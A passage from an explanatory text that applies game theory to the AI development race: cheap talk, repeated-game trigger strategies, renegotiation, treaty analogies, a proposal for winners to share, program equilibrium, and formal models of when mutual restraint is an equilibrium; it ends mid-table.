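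Agranov finds that, on average, talk has helped pairs more than larger groups. But this finding comes from comparing separate studies, and she knows of no study that directly tests how group size changes the effect of talking.

### What a signature can do

These experiments support part of Aumann's argument. People who intend to race also sign, so a signature is poor evidence of intent. But signing can still influence signers who are undecided. Blume and Ortmann credit Farrell with the idea that when players' announcements form an equilibrium, that equilibrium becomes a focal point, which makes the players more likely to choose it. Before signing, A might expect a race because both developers are used to racing. Afterwards, each knows the other has the same plan in mind. If each also thinks the other takes the plan seriously, restraint can become the best reply.

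How much a signature helps would therefore depend on when the developers sign. A company that has already reserved its chips and scheduled its next large training run is like the Barcelona senders who chose their action before writing their message. Its rivals have less reason to trust its promise than if it had signed before making those plans.

A refusal to sign can be more informative than a signature, because a developer that intends to restrain itself has good reason to say so. When senders in Charness's experiment chose before sending their messages, 32 of the 33 who announced that they were racing had chosen to race. Outside the laboratory, a developer might also refuse because its lawyers fear an antitrust suit, and its rivals could then mistake legal caution for a plan to race.

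## Can the threat of a renewed race keep developers to the agreement?

Signing a promise doesn't change what a developer gains by breaking it, so both developers still race in a prisoner's dilemma played once. But companies that compete for years can respond to each other. If A breaks the agreement this year, B can race next year, and A knows this when deciding whether to break it. Game theorists model this as a repeated game, in which the same players play the same game round after round and can base each choice on what everyone did before.

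Suppose the two developers play the earlier prisoner's dilemma in every round. Each gets 9 if both hold back and 7 if both race. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0.

### The trigger strategy

A developer with a trigger strategy restrains itself until it sees another developer race, then races in every later round. Whether this threat deters a breach depends on how much the developers care about the future. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a developer gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next round is worth 9 now.

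If both developers keep the agreement, each gets

9 + 9δ + 9δ² + … = 9/(1 − δ).

A developer that breaks it gets 10 once and 7 in every later round:

10 + 7δ + 7δ² + … = 10 + 7δ/(1 − δ).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good when 9 ≥ 10(1 − δ) + 7δ, which simplifies to

δ ≥ (10 − 9)/(10 − 7) = 1/3.

A developer that breaches the agreement gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round, so it does better by complying if its discount factor is above 1/3. If a round lasts a year, that means discounting the future at less than 200% a year, so even a fairly impatient developer will comply. But the longer a breach goes unnoticed, the longer a round effectively lasts, and the less the punishment deters.

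A developer would also carry out the threat if it expected its rival to do the same. If B will race in every round from then on, A's best reply is to race too, so the two trigger strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

The more a player can gain by breaking an agreement, the more it must value future payoffs for the threat of punishment to deter it. In his Nobel lecture, *War and Peace*, Aumann (2005) warned that impatience can prevent peace: "If you want peace now, you may well never get peace." In his example, Rowena can split some money evenly with Colin, so that each gets 10, or take 100 and leave him 1. Colin can cancel the split, which leaves both with nothing. If he threatens to do so forever after one greedy split, the same formula gives (100 − 10)/(100 − 0), so Rowena needs a discount factor of at least 0.9 to keep splitting evenly.

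Repetition doesn't remove the need for trust, because racing in every round is still an equilibrium. Suppose each developer chooses at the start between the trigger strategy and always racing. This choice is a stag hunt, even though each round is a prisoner's dilemma. With a discount factor of 1/2, the trigger strategy earns 1 more in total than always racing if the rival has also chosen it, and 7 less if the rival always races. A developer therefore needs to be 7/8 sure that its rival has chosen the trigger strategy, as in the two-developer game. A more patient developer, with a discount factor of 0.9, needs to be only about 29% sure.

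### The folk theorem

A developer can always get at least 7 per round by racing, and its rival can hold it to 7 by racing too. By the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough, an equilibrium of the repeated game can produce, or come as close as we like to, any outcome that gives each player more on average than the others can hold it to. In Aumann's summary, repetition "acts as an enforcement mechanism".

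The theorem also supports many outcomes besides steady restraint. The developers could restrain in odd rounds and race in even ones, for an average of 8 each. Or A could race in every tenth round while B always restrained. A would then average 9.1 and B 8.1, and a patient B would accept this because the alternative is 7. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *A Course in Game Theory*, call the set of equilibrium outcomes "huge" and conclude that equilibrium "lacks predictive power" here. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, shows that perfect equilibrium puts virtually no restriction on what we might observe over any finite stretch of such a game, so five years of either racing or restraint would be compatible with an equilibrium.

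The developers can also fight over which of the many possible agreements to adopt. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon models states that first bargain over a deal and then enforce it through a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Caring about the future makes the deal easier to enforce, but it also gives each state a reason to hold out for better terms, which delays agreement. B might likewise keep racing for a while rather than accept an agreement worth 8.1 to it and 9.1 to A.

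### When there may be no next round

The trigger strategy needs a later round in which to punish a breach. If the developers know which round will be the last, the agreement fails by backward reasoning, as B's threats against a series of newcomers did. Nobody can punish a breach in the last round, so both developers race in it, and restraint in the earlier rounds earns no reward. Osborne and Rubinstein explain that in any finite repetition of the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium outcome is for both players to defect every time. Developers that expected a particular system to settle the race in a particular year would face this problem.

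People in experiments don't behave this way, and Rubinstein and Osborne disagree about why. Rubinstein thinks people ignore the last round until it is close, so a game without a fixed end describes their reasoning better. Osborne thinks the problem is backward reasoning itself, and that a game without a fixed end explains little because it is consistent with almost any behavior. They agree that such a game suits players who believe after each round that there will be another.

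An uncertain end weakens the agreement less than a known one. If the game continues after each round with probability s, whatever the players do, a developer should multiply its discount factor by s. In the AI race experiment described earlier, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each of the later rounds, which lowers a perfectly patient player's discount factor from 1 to 0.8. With our payoffs and a δ of 0.9, the trigger strategy works even if the game has a 63% chance of ending after each round.

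The agreement is in more danger if racing can end the contest. Suppose a developer racing alone has a probability w of winning a lead that its rival can never close. The winner then gets 10 in every later round and the rival gets 0. (For simplicity, nobody wins such a lead while both race.) The rival can now punish the cheat only with probability 1 − w, so the condition becomes δ(1 − w) ≥ 1/3. With a δ of 0.9, the agreement again survives until w reaches 63%. But a decisive lead would probably be worth more than 10 per round, and if it were worth 20, the agreement would fail once w passed about 14.5%. If racing alone for one round were certain to win the lead, the agreement would fail even at 10 per round, however patient the developers were.

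A disaster would also leave nobody to punish the breach, but the risk of one discourages cheating, because a developer that cheats would lose its own future payoffs too. If any round in which someone races has a 10% chance of a disaster that reduces both developers' later payoffs to 0, the discount factor needed for restraint falls from 0.33 to about 0.26. The risk has this effect only if the developer tempted to race believes in it.

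### Both would rather forgive

So far B has carried out its threat because it expected A to race. But suppose A races once and then calls B to apologize. If they carry out the threat, each gets 7 per round from now on. If they overlook the breach and start again, each gets 9. Both prefer to start again, so if A can foresee this conversation, the threat won't deter it.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, consider it inconsistent to assume that players can agree to cooperate at the start but not after a breach. They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is worse for both players than another of its continuations. The trigger strategies fail this test because racing after a breach gives each developer 7, while cooperating gives each 9. Racing in every round whatever happens passes, because that plan contains no better continuation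 to return to. Farrell and Maskin report that Bernheim and Ray (1989) independently arrived at the same condition in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*.

Debraj Ray explains the paradox with a two-round game in his lecture notes, also called *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (2006). We can build a similar example for developers. This year they are in the prisoner's dilemma. By next year the technology will be more dangerous, and they will be in the two-developer game, where joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria. They agree to restrain this year, and to restrain next year only if neither has raced. A developer that breaches the agreement gains 1 this year and loses 2 next year, so a discount factor of 1/2 is enough to deter a breach, even though everyone knows when the game will end. But if A races this year, both will know next year that they can still get 9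 each by restraining, instead of 7 by racing. If they can talk, they will probably agree to restrain. A therefore does not fear punishment, and the agreement fails this year.

Some economists think forgiveness is harder to arrange than this. Farrell and Maskin describe a 1989 theory by Geir Asheim in which any player can insist at any time on returning to the original plan. Suppose B accepts A's apology and A goes back to restraint. B could then race, gain 10 at A's expense, and say it was only carrying out the original punishment. A can foresee this, so it may be afraid to propose a fresh start.

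Antitrust law might also make the threat of a renewed race more believable. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) points out that firms may be unable to negotiate openly where cooperation among them is illegal, which makes it less plausible that they will always reach the outcome that is better for all of them. A legal ban on talks would make it harder for developers to reach a pact, but also harder for them to agree to call off a punishment.

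### A punishment that pays the punisher

B would have no reason to forgive A early if B gained from punishing A. In the prisoner's dilemma, B can gain if A makes amends by restraining for one round while B races.

| Round | A's action and payoff | B's action and payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | Races, 10 | Restrains, 0 |
| Amends | Restrains, 0 | Races, 10 |
| Every later round | Restrains, 9 | Restrains, 9 |

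If A refuses to make amends and races instead, the punishment starts again in the next round. Three conditions must hold for the developers to follow this plan:

- B must want to punish. It gets 10 in the round of amends and would get 9 by forgiving, so it does.
- A must not want to break the agreement in the first place. Over the two rounds, a breach gives it 10 + 0δ and compliance gives it 9 + 9δ, so a discount factor of 1/9 is enough.
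- After a breach, A must be willing to make amends. If it does so now, it gets 0 and then 9. If it puts this off for a round, it gets 7 and then 0. Making amends now is at least as good when 9δ ≥ 7, so δ must be at least 7/9.

The plan therefore works if the discount factor is at least 7/9, or about 0.78, compared with 1/3 for the trigger strategy. Farrell and Maskin use the same kind of punishment in a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone cooperator loses 1 and the defector gets 3. Both thresholds are 1/3 in that game. Ours are so far apart because a developer makes amends by restraining alone, which is a large sacrifice of 7. Van Damme's *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1986) showed that, if players are sufficiently patient, punishments from which the punisher always profits can support every outcome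 that the folk theorem allows.

A developer might refuse such a penalty, because it would have to hold back, in full view of its investors and staff, while its rival developed at full speed with its consent. If its discount factor is 0.9, it will refuse when the chance that the rival will use that round to win a lasting lead is more than about 14%. The trigger strategy would still work with a chance of up to 63%. A milder penalty doesn't help much. If a partial slowdown has proportional effects and A goes only two-thirds of the way from racing to restraint, A gets 7/3 and B gets 9, which is the least that B would accept instead of forgiving. The required discount factor falls only to 0.7.

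The penalty also requires B to race, which is odd if the agreement exists because racing is dangerous. When the danger is great enough that a developer racing alone gets only 8, B would rather forgive A and get 9. The developers are then playing the two-developer game, where neither gains by breaking the agreement alone, but they can no longer rely on this kind of punishment for reassurance.

### How many parties can hold an agreement together?

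With more than two parties, everyone who punishes a breach may suffer from the punishment. Economists have studied this problem most closely for environmental treaties, which no court can force a country to obey. Barrett (1998) adapts the plan above to many countries. After a breach, the offender must cut its pollution while all the others stop cutting theirs.

In a simple case of his model, each country that cuts pollution gives every country, itself included, a benefit d, at a cost to itself of c. The cost is greater than d, so no country wants to act alone. While N − 1 countries punish the offender, each of them gets d from the offender's efforts. If they forgave it and everyone cooperated, each would get dN − c. They will therefore carry out the punishment only if

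d ≥ dN − c, or N ≤ 1 + c/d.

This limit holds even for countries that are almost perfectly patient. If d is 3 and c is 4, full cooperation can survive among only two countries. If d is 1 and c is 149, it can survive among 150, but each then gains only 1 from the whole treaty. Barrett argues that no other strategy can do better if the parties must also be unwilling to renegotiate.

The same arithmetic would apply to developers if each one's restraint made all of them safer. Suppose a developer loses 5 by showing restraint, and its restraint is worth 1 to every developer, itself included. An agreement among six developers can then hold, and each gains 1 from it. If restraint is worth 2 to every developer, the six would gain 7 each by cooperating, but full cooperation can hold only in an industry of three or fewer. This is because punishing a developer that breaks the agreement means suspending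 restraint, which hurts the others more when restraint is worth more to them.

Countries may also decline to join. An example from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) uses another of Barrett's models, in which treaty members choose their pollution cuts together and outsiders choose alone. Only three of ten countries join. Total benefits rise from 38,000 without a treaty to 57,200, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation, and each outsider does better than each member. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded from two models that such agreements can do little when many countries share a resource.

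Actual treaties are larger than this might suggest. The average environmental agreement has 25 members, according to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. But a large membership isn't evidence of much cooperation, because a treaty may require little more than its members would have done anyway. In the Kyoto Protocol's first period, 35 countries accepted targets that averaged only 5% below their 1990 emissions.

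The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals is the best counterexample, because nearly every country joined and the treaty is phasing out the most harmful substances. Barrett (1998) explains that the benefits of a ban were so large relative to its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. It was harder to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty. The protocol restricts trade with non-members, but Kyoto had no comparable way to deter countries from staying out.

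Trade restrictions have limits too. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett warns that strong restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy, and recommends separate but linked agreements on individual gases. AI developers would similarly find it easier to punish a breach if they could withhold something the offender needed, such as computing power or access to shared research, without doing themselves much harm. They could then punish the offender while still exercising restraint themselves.

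## Can a promise that the winner will share hold both developers back?

The threat of a renewed race doesn't deter a developer that can win permanently by racing once. In *How LDT helps reduce the AI arms race*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Leake (2023) proposed a reward instead. Whichever developer first built a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would use it partly for its rival's benefit, but only if the rival had also held back.

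### Alice and Bob

Leake imagines Alice and Bob as the heads of two AI companies. Each wants to build a superintelligence that will take over the world and remake it according to its owner's values. Both would like to go slower, because a superintelligence built in a hurry might not share anybody's values and might kill everyone. But each worries that the other would take advantage of a slowdown to win.

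Leake gives Alice and Bob the same procedure. Alice slows her company down, and if she wins anyway, she tells her superintelligence to pursue a mixture of her values and Bob's. The weight on Bob's values depends on how likely he was to win instead and how likely it is that both were following the procedure.

Alice could lie about her intentions, but Leake argues that she couldn't fool the superintelligence Bob would have if he won. Bob could ask it whether she would have kept her promise, and give her nothing if it said no. Alice therefore gains from Bob's victory only if she would have shared her own.

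The "LDT" in the title stands for logical decision theory. Roughly, it tells an agent to choose as if it were deciding what its way of reasoning recommends everywhere that reasoning occurs, including in other people's accurate predictions of the agent. Such an agent may keep a promise that no longer benefits it, because it does better overall if others can foresee that it will. Leake thinks we can count on people to cooperate if they understand this and are generally rational.

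### What sharing does to the payoffs

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the risk of a disaster that leaves both developers with nothing is 10% if both hold back, 40% if one races and 60% if both race. If there is no disaster, one of them wins. Each has a 50% chance of winning if they go at the same pace, while a lone racer has an 80% chance. The whole prize is worth 1 to a developer and half is worth 0.707, since the first half of an enormous prize probably matters more than the second.

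| What they do | A's payoff without sharing | A's payoff with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.9 × 0.707 = 0.636 |
| Only A races | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Only B races | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Both race | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.20 |

Without sharing, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A gets a higher payoff from racing than from restraining, whether B restrains (0.48 against 0.45) or races (0.20 against 0.12). If the winner were certain to share after both developers restrained, the game would be a stag hunt, and A would restrain if it were at least 34% sure that B would too.

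Sharing is a kind of insurance. Each developer gives up half the prize when it wins and receives half when it loses, which is a good trade only if half the prize is worth more than half as much as the whole. If half were worth exactly 0.5, sharing would leave the value of joint restraint at 0.45. Sharing makes restraint the better choice only if half the prize is worth more than about 0.533.

A developer also has to believe that racing is dangerous. If A thought the risk from racing alone was below about 20%, it would expect more than 0.636 from racing and would turn the deal down. Leake acknowledges that if Alice is sure her superintelligence will be safe however fast she builds it, Bob has little to offer her.

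### When the winner has already won

Suppose both developers restrain and A wins. Sharing gives A 0.707, and keeping everything gives it 1. B has lost and can't punish A, so A keeps everything, which means the promise to share isn't subgame-perfect. Both developers can foresee that the winner won't share, so restraint is worth only 0.45 to them and they race.

Without Bob's check, the plan isn't even a Nash equilibrium. If A expected B to share, A could restrain itself, secretly plan to keep everything, and average 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.707) = 0.768, more than the 0.636 it would get by sharing honestly.

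The check makes honest sharing the best option for A. If B's superintelligence always recognizes a developer that wouldn't have shared, a cheat gets only 0.45 by restraining or 0.48 by racing. If it never misjudges an honest developer, it only has to catch a cheat about 41% of the time for honest sharing to remain best. But Leake's argument does require that A settle, before it wins, whether it is a developer that shares. If A can decide again after winning, it still prefers keeping everything, worth 1, to sharing, worth 0.707.

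### Why would Bob expect Alice to share?

In a comment on the post, DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, asked why Bob would be so confident that Alice would follow the procedure. DiGiovanni objected that if Leake was claiming only that the procedure is an equilibrium when both use it, there are other equilibria too.

He illustrated this with a simple model in which disaster is certain if both speed up and impossible otherwise. If only one speeds up, that developer wins 80% of the time. Alice might speed up and expect Bob to put up with it, since a 20% chance of winning is better for him than certain disaster. But Bob might expect the same of Alice. If each speeds up to make the other back down, both lose everything.

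Sharing wouldn't deter Bob in this model anyway. He values half the prize exactly half as much as all of it, and racing adds no danger if Alice holds back. Suppose Alice holds back and promises Bob half the prize if she wins, provided he holds back too. Bob gets 0.8 by racing and at most 0.75 by holding back, even if he keeps everything when he wins. DiGiovanni described his numbers as random, so this doesn't refute the proposal, but it shows that whether sharing works depends heavily on the payoffs.

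He also pointed out that the procedure has Alice slow down now but share only much later, after she wins. She can intend today to share, but that intention doesn't bind her, and someone else may control the superintelligence by then. DiGiovanni agreed that she has some incentive to make her successors more likely to share, but he doubted that anything she does before winning could guarantee it.

Leake's post partly answers this. Bob's superintelligence would refuse to reward an Alice who would change her mind after winning, so she has a reason to become someone who wouldn't. This incentive exists only if she expects Bob to check whether she would have shared, and to share with her if she passes. But Bob must choose his pace years before he has a superintelligence to ask, so the check can keep him from rewarding a cheat but can't tell him in time whether Alice is one.

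Another commenter described the same difficulty, saying that Alice and Bob will race if they start out expecting too little reward for restraint. This is the same equilibrium selection problem as before, but with a much larger prize.

Other commenters were more worried about the people involved. One thought the head of a leading AI company would probably have long experience of deception and would be suspicious of a clever argument for slowing down. This commenter had more faith in licences, whistleblower protections and mandatory outside evaluations. Another thought the idea could be explained without decision theory, by appealing to honour, but feared that bitter enemies would rather gamble on total victory than see each other get anything.

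Developers can also share before either has won. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a self-enforcing pact in which the lagging developer agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side can stop cooperating if the other does, so the pact doesn't rely on the generosity of a winner who no longer needs anything. But when the rewards for being first are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large.

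### Programs that read each other

Bob's check would be more useful if he could run it before deciding how fast to go. Game theorists have studied an idealized version in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) calls a Nash equilibrium of this game a program equilibrium.

He proposed a one-line program for the prisoner's dilemma. In our terms, it restrains if the other program is identical to it and races otherwise. If A and B both submit this program in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the texts match and each gets 9. If A submits anything else, B's program races and A gets at most 7. Neither developer gains by switching programs, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though they play only once.

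A developer also risks very little by submitting this program. The program holds back only if the other developer submits an identical one, so the developer can't end up holding back alone.

Tennenholtz's second theorem covers any game with finitely many players and actions. Let vᵢ be the most that player i can get when the others do all they can to hold its payoff down. Writing sᵢ for player i's strategy and s₋ᵢ for everyone else's,

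vᵢ = min over s₋ᵢ of max over sᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

Under the theorem, a set of payoffs can result from a program equilibrium exactly when some combination of strategies produces it and every player i gets at least vᵢ. To prove this, Tennenholtz wrote a longer program that lists an assigned strategy for each player and a punishment for each possible deviator. Everyone submits the same text. If all the texts match, each program plays its assigned strategy. If player i's text is different, the others' programs play the strategies that hold i to vᵢ.

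The result resembles the folk theorem for repeated games, but here the punishment comes in the same round as the breach, so it works even if one round decides everything.

### Almost anything can be an equilibrium

As in a repeated game, the players can also settle on very lopsided deals, as long as each gets at least vᵢ, which is 7 in our prisoner's dilemma.

In Filan's *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld says that "in some sense, almost everything can happen," and describes a game in which each player can either take $1 or give the other $3. In one equilibrium, the first player's program gives 60% of the time and the second's always gives, so the first player gets $3.40 on average and the second gets $1.80. The second accepts this because any other program would leave it with at most $1.

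Both developers racing can also be an equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that every equilibrium in which players choose actions without randomizing remains an equilibrium when they choose programs instead. If B's program always races without reading A's program, A can do no better than race too.

DiGiovanni noted in another discussion that a rival's program might insist on a deal that was barely better for you than mutual defection. He thinks players in the same position can coordinate on full cooperation fairly easily. When their positions differ, several outcomes may look fair. For example, a developer with an 80% chance of winning might think it deserves 80% of the prize, while its rival sees an equal split as the obvious compromise.

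### An extra space

Tennenholtz's program is extremely fragile. Oesterheld points out that an extra space in one copy would make both programs defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives the example of two programs with the same strategy, one written in C++ and the other in Python, that would both defect because their source code differs.

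One remedy is a program that holds back if it finds a proof that the other developer's program will hold back. When two such programs meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this apparent deadlock. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.

1. Let P be the statement that both programs restrain.
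2. If P had a proof, each program would find it and restrain, so P would be true.
3. The system can prove step 2 just by examining the programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P. Both programs find the proof and restrain.

Critch showed that a version of this works even when the programs search only for proofs up to a certain length, if that limit is high enough. The two programs no longer have to be identical. But Oesterheld notes that the logic doesn't depend on which action is good. If both programs looked for a proof that the other would race, and raced if they found one, they would both race.

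Another remedy is for each program to simulate the other and copy its choice. To keep the two from simulating each other forever, each has a small chance of choosing restraint without running the simulation. If that chance is 5%, a program that always raced against it would average 7.15 in our prisoner's dilemma, well short of the 9 it would get from mutual restraint. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) found that this simple method can't reach all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's theorem allows, even with two players.

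### What developers would have to show each other

No company is governed by a one-line program, but Duclaux and colleagues count company bylaws, constitutions and the weights of an AI model as programs. Oesterheld mentions that governments already have rules others can read, such as a policy of never negotiating with terrorists. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models to interpret other players' strategies approximately, which might eventually help with rules too long or vague for formal proofs.

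A developer might adopt a rule under which it holds back, and shares if it wins, provided its rival has adopted an equivalent rule. Otherwise it races and keeps everything. With the invented numbers above, two developers following this rule would get 0.636 each. If one of them adopted a different rule instead, it would set off a race and get 0.20.

The rival would have to be able to see any change in the rule. Duclaux and colleagues model different degrees of transparency between programs. If a program has no information about its opponent, choosing a program is effectively choosing an action in the original game, and in a prisoner's dilemma both players defect. In their experiments, greater transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that emerged as more successful programs spread through a population.

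A developer that can see its rival's rule also needs to know that the rival can't ignore it. DiGiovanni warns that reading another AI's source code doesn't automatically justify trust, because you also have to verify that the code governs what the AI does. Tennenholtz assumes that players carry out whatever their programs choose. For AI developers, ensuring this is most of the problem, since a winner free to override its own rule would again be choosing between 0.707 and 1. The developers would have to build the sharing into the superintelligence itself, in a form the winner couldn't remove, and let each other inspect it before either knew who would win.

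## When is mutual restraint an equilibrium of the AI race?

In the examples so far, we chose the developers' payoffs to illustrate a point. Since 2016, researchers have tried to derive the payoffs from assumptions about profits, danger and the chance of winning. They have reached different conclusions about whether joint restraint is an equilibrium, mostly because they make different assumptions about how much a disaster would harm a developer and whether rivals can respond before one developer's lead becomes decisive.

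### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Axios called the developers' situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma", and others have described countries similarly. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that arms control would be extremely unstable in a tight race to superintelligence, because a country that fell months behind might never catch up. Hunter Ash, who describes himself as far from the AI safety camp, argued in 2026 that superintelligence has no counterpart to nuclear deterrence. In his view, a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but if superintelligence is as dangerous as its critics think, building it is the same act as using it, so a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. Ash thought deterrence could work only if the probability of disaster was "well north of 50%".

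*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, answers both with a small model. If neither side builds a superintelligence, both get 0. If only one side builds one, that side loses control of it with probability p, and both sides lose D. Otherwise the builder gains W and the other side loses W. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first.

Against a rival that holds back, building is worth (1 − p)W − pD on average, and holding back is worth 0. Joint restraint is therefore an equilibrium when

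p ≥ W/(W + D).

If disaster is as bad as winning is good, p must be at least 50%, which is close to Ash's figure. If disaster is 9 times as bad, 10% is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

In this model, a side holds back because it fears losing control of its own system, so restraint doesn't depend on retaliation. The formula also doesn't include how bad Ash thinks losing the race would be, because a side can't lose to a rival that isn't building.

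The worry matters once a side is unsure what its rival will do. Building is still the best reply to a rival that builds, so this is a stag hunt. Under the post's payoffs, restraint is a side's best choice only if it thinks the probability that its rival will also hold back is at least (1 − p)W/(pD). If disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 100% when p is 10% and 44% when p is 20%, and restraint is risk-dominant only if p is above about 18%. If losing the race were as bad as the disaster, the threshold at a 20% risk would rise to 80%. So the post is right that a prisoner's dilemma isn't the only possibility, but at the risk levels where restraint first becomes an equilibrium, each side must be almost certain that the other will hold back.

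One commenter questioned whether leaders would see disaster as so much worse than victory. Building superintelligence quickly could allow an individual to live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. A leader who thought this way might value winning about as much as they feared disaster, and the threshold would return to 50%.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find a similar threshold. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human mental work, gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that develops at the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below 1/2, of getting there first.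 Before subtracting c, accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (1/2 − x)(A − B). If this gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, joint restraint and joint acceleration are both equilibria.

For example, if x is 30% and the first country gets 10 more than the second, a country that accelerates alone gains 2 before subtracting c. If c is 4, joint restraint is an equilibrium, and each country needs to be at least 50% sure that the other will hold back. Joint acceleration is always an equilibrium in this model because c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country can't make itself any safer by holding back once its rival has accelerated.

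Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Grace (2026), by contrast, argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast isn't clearly in a developer's own interest. If going fast were bad for a developer whatever its rivals did, developers would need no agreement to slow down.

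### What the early model left out

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) was the first influential formal model of the AI race. In it, teams choose how much safety to give up for speed. Competition leads them to skimp on safety, and knowing more about each other's progress can make this worse, according to the summary in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026). The model assumes that each team chooses only once and that a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to its worst enemy. Later models drop one or both assumptions.

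Roussel and colleagues keep the single choice, but in their model a disaster can do more harm than winning does good. Each of two states either pauses, which removes the danger, or races, which brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if that state wins. They base the 15% loosely on expert surveys. Even if both pause, one eventually wins safely. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe harms each state by C.

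Their formulas give these thresholds for two equally capable states:

| Value of a safe loss | Chance that a lone racer wins | Both pausing is an equilibrium if | Both racing is an equilibrium if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | C is at least 1.6 | C is at most 8.9 |
| 0.3 | 82% | C is at least 0.8 | C is at most 5.9 |
| 0 | 68% | C is at least 0.8 | C is at most 2.2 |

In the first row, a moratorium is an equilibrium if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Racing is also an equilibrium unless a catastrophe is almost 9 times as bad. Between those values both are equilibria, so the states need to trust each other. A moratorium is easier to sustain if the loser keeps more or if racing alone gives less of an advantage. The LessWrong post assumes that a lone builder is certain to win, which would raise the 1.6 to 2.3.

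Roussel and colleagues think conditions for a moratorium are improving, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. These show that more people take the danger seriously, but not how governments compare a catastrophe with losing to a rival, which is what C and W measure.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

The assumption that each side chooses only once is harder to accept for companies that watch each other's products every month. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximizing firms that can change speed at any moment and see each other's progress immediately. A firm that stops can start again, which was not possible in Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*.

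Each firm chooses a speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which is racing. Its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which could represent progress in alignment research or institutional preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger unless a firm's capability exceeds the threshold. If either firm's does, both face the same hazard, which is the rate at which a disaster might strike. The hazard depends on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold, and never falls as that distance grows. A pause above the threshold doesn't end the danger until the threshold catches up, because the risk comes from systems that already exist.

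A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm with capability A₁ and a rival with capability A₂ earns profit at the rate

exp(αA₁ − βA₂), with α > β > 0.

At full speed, a firm's own progress makes its profit grow at rate α, and its rival's progress makes that profit shrink at rate β. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at rate α − β. Fudenberg and Koh call it pacing when both firms advance exactly as fast as the safety threshold. Each firm's profit then grows more slowly, at rate g(α − β), but without danger.

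The hazard may rise as a race goes on, so they condense it into a single number. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make an endless race, starting at the safety threshold, worth exactly as much to a firm as it is under the true hazard. If firms discount future profits at rate r, each unit of current profit is worth

- 1/(r − g(α − β)) if both firms pace forever, and
- 1/(r − (α − β) + effective hazard) if both race forever.

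Fudenberg and Koh mostly study Markov perfect equilibria. These are subgame-perfect equilibria in which firms' choices depend only on their current capabilities and the current safety threshold, not on how they got there. They ask when each of two plans is such an equilibrium. Under the racing plan, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing plan, a firm that is behind races until it draws level, while the leader decides when, if ever, to wait for it. Once level, the firms pace if they are on the threshold and pause if they are a little above it. If they are so far above it that waiting isn't worthwhile, they race.

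The paper uses several sets of numbers, and in one of them α is 2, β is 1 and g is 1/2.

| Effective hazard | In this example | Which plans are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
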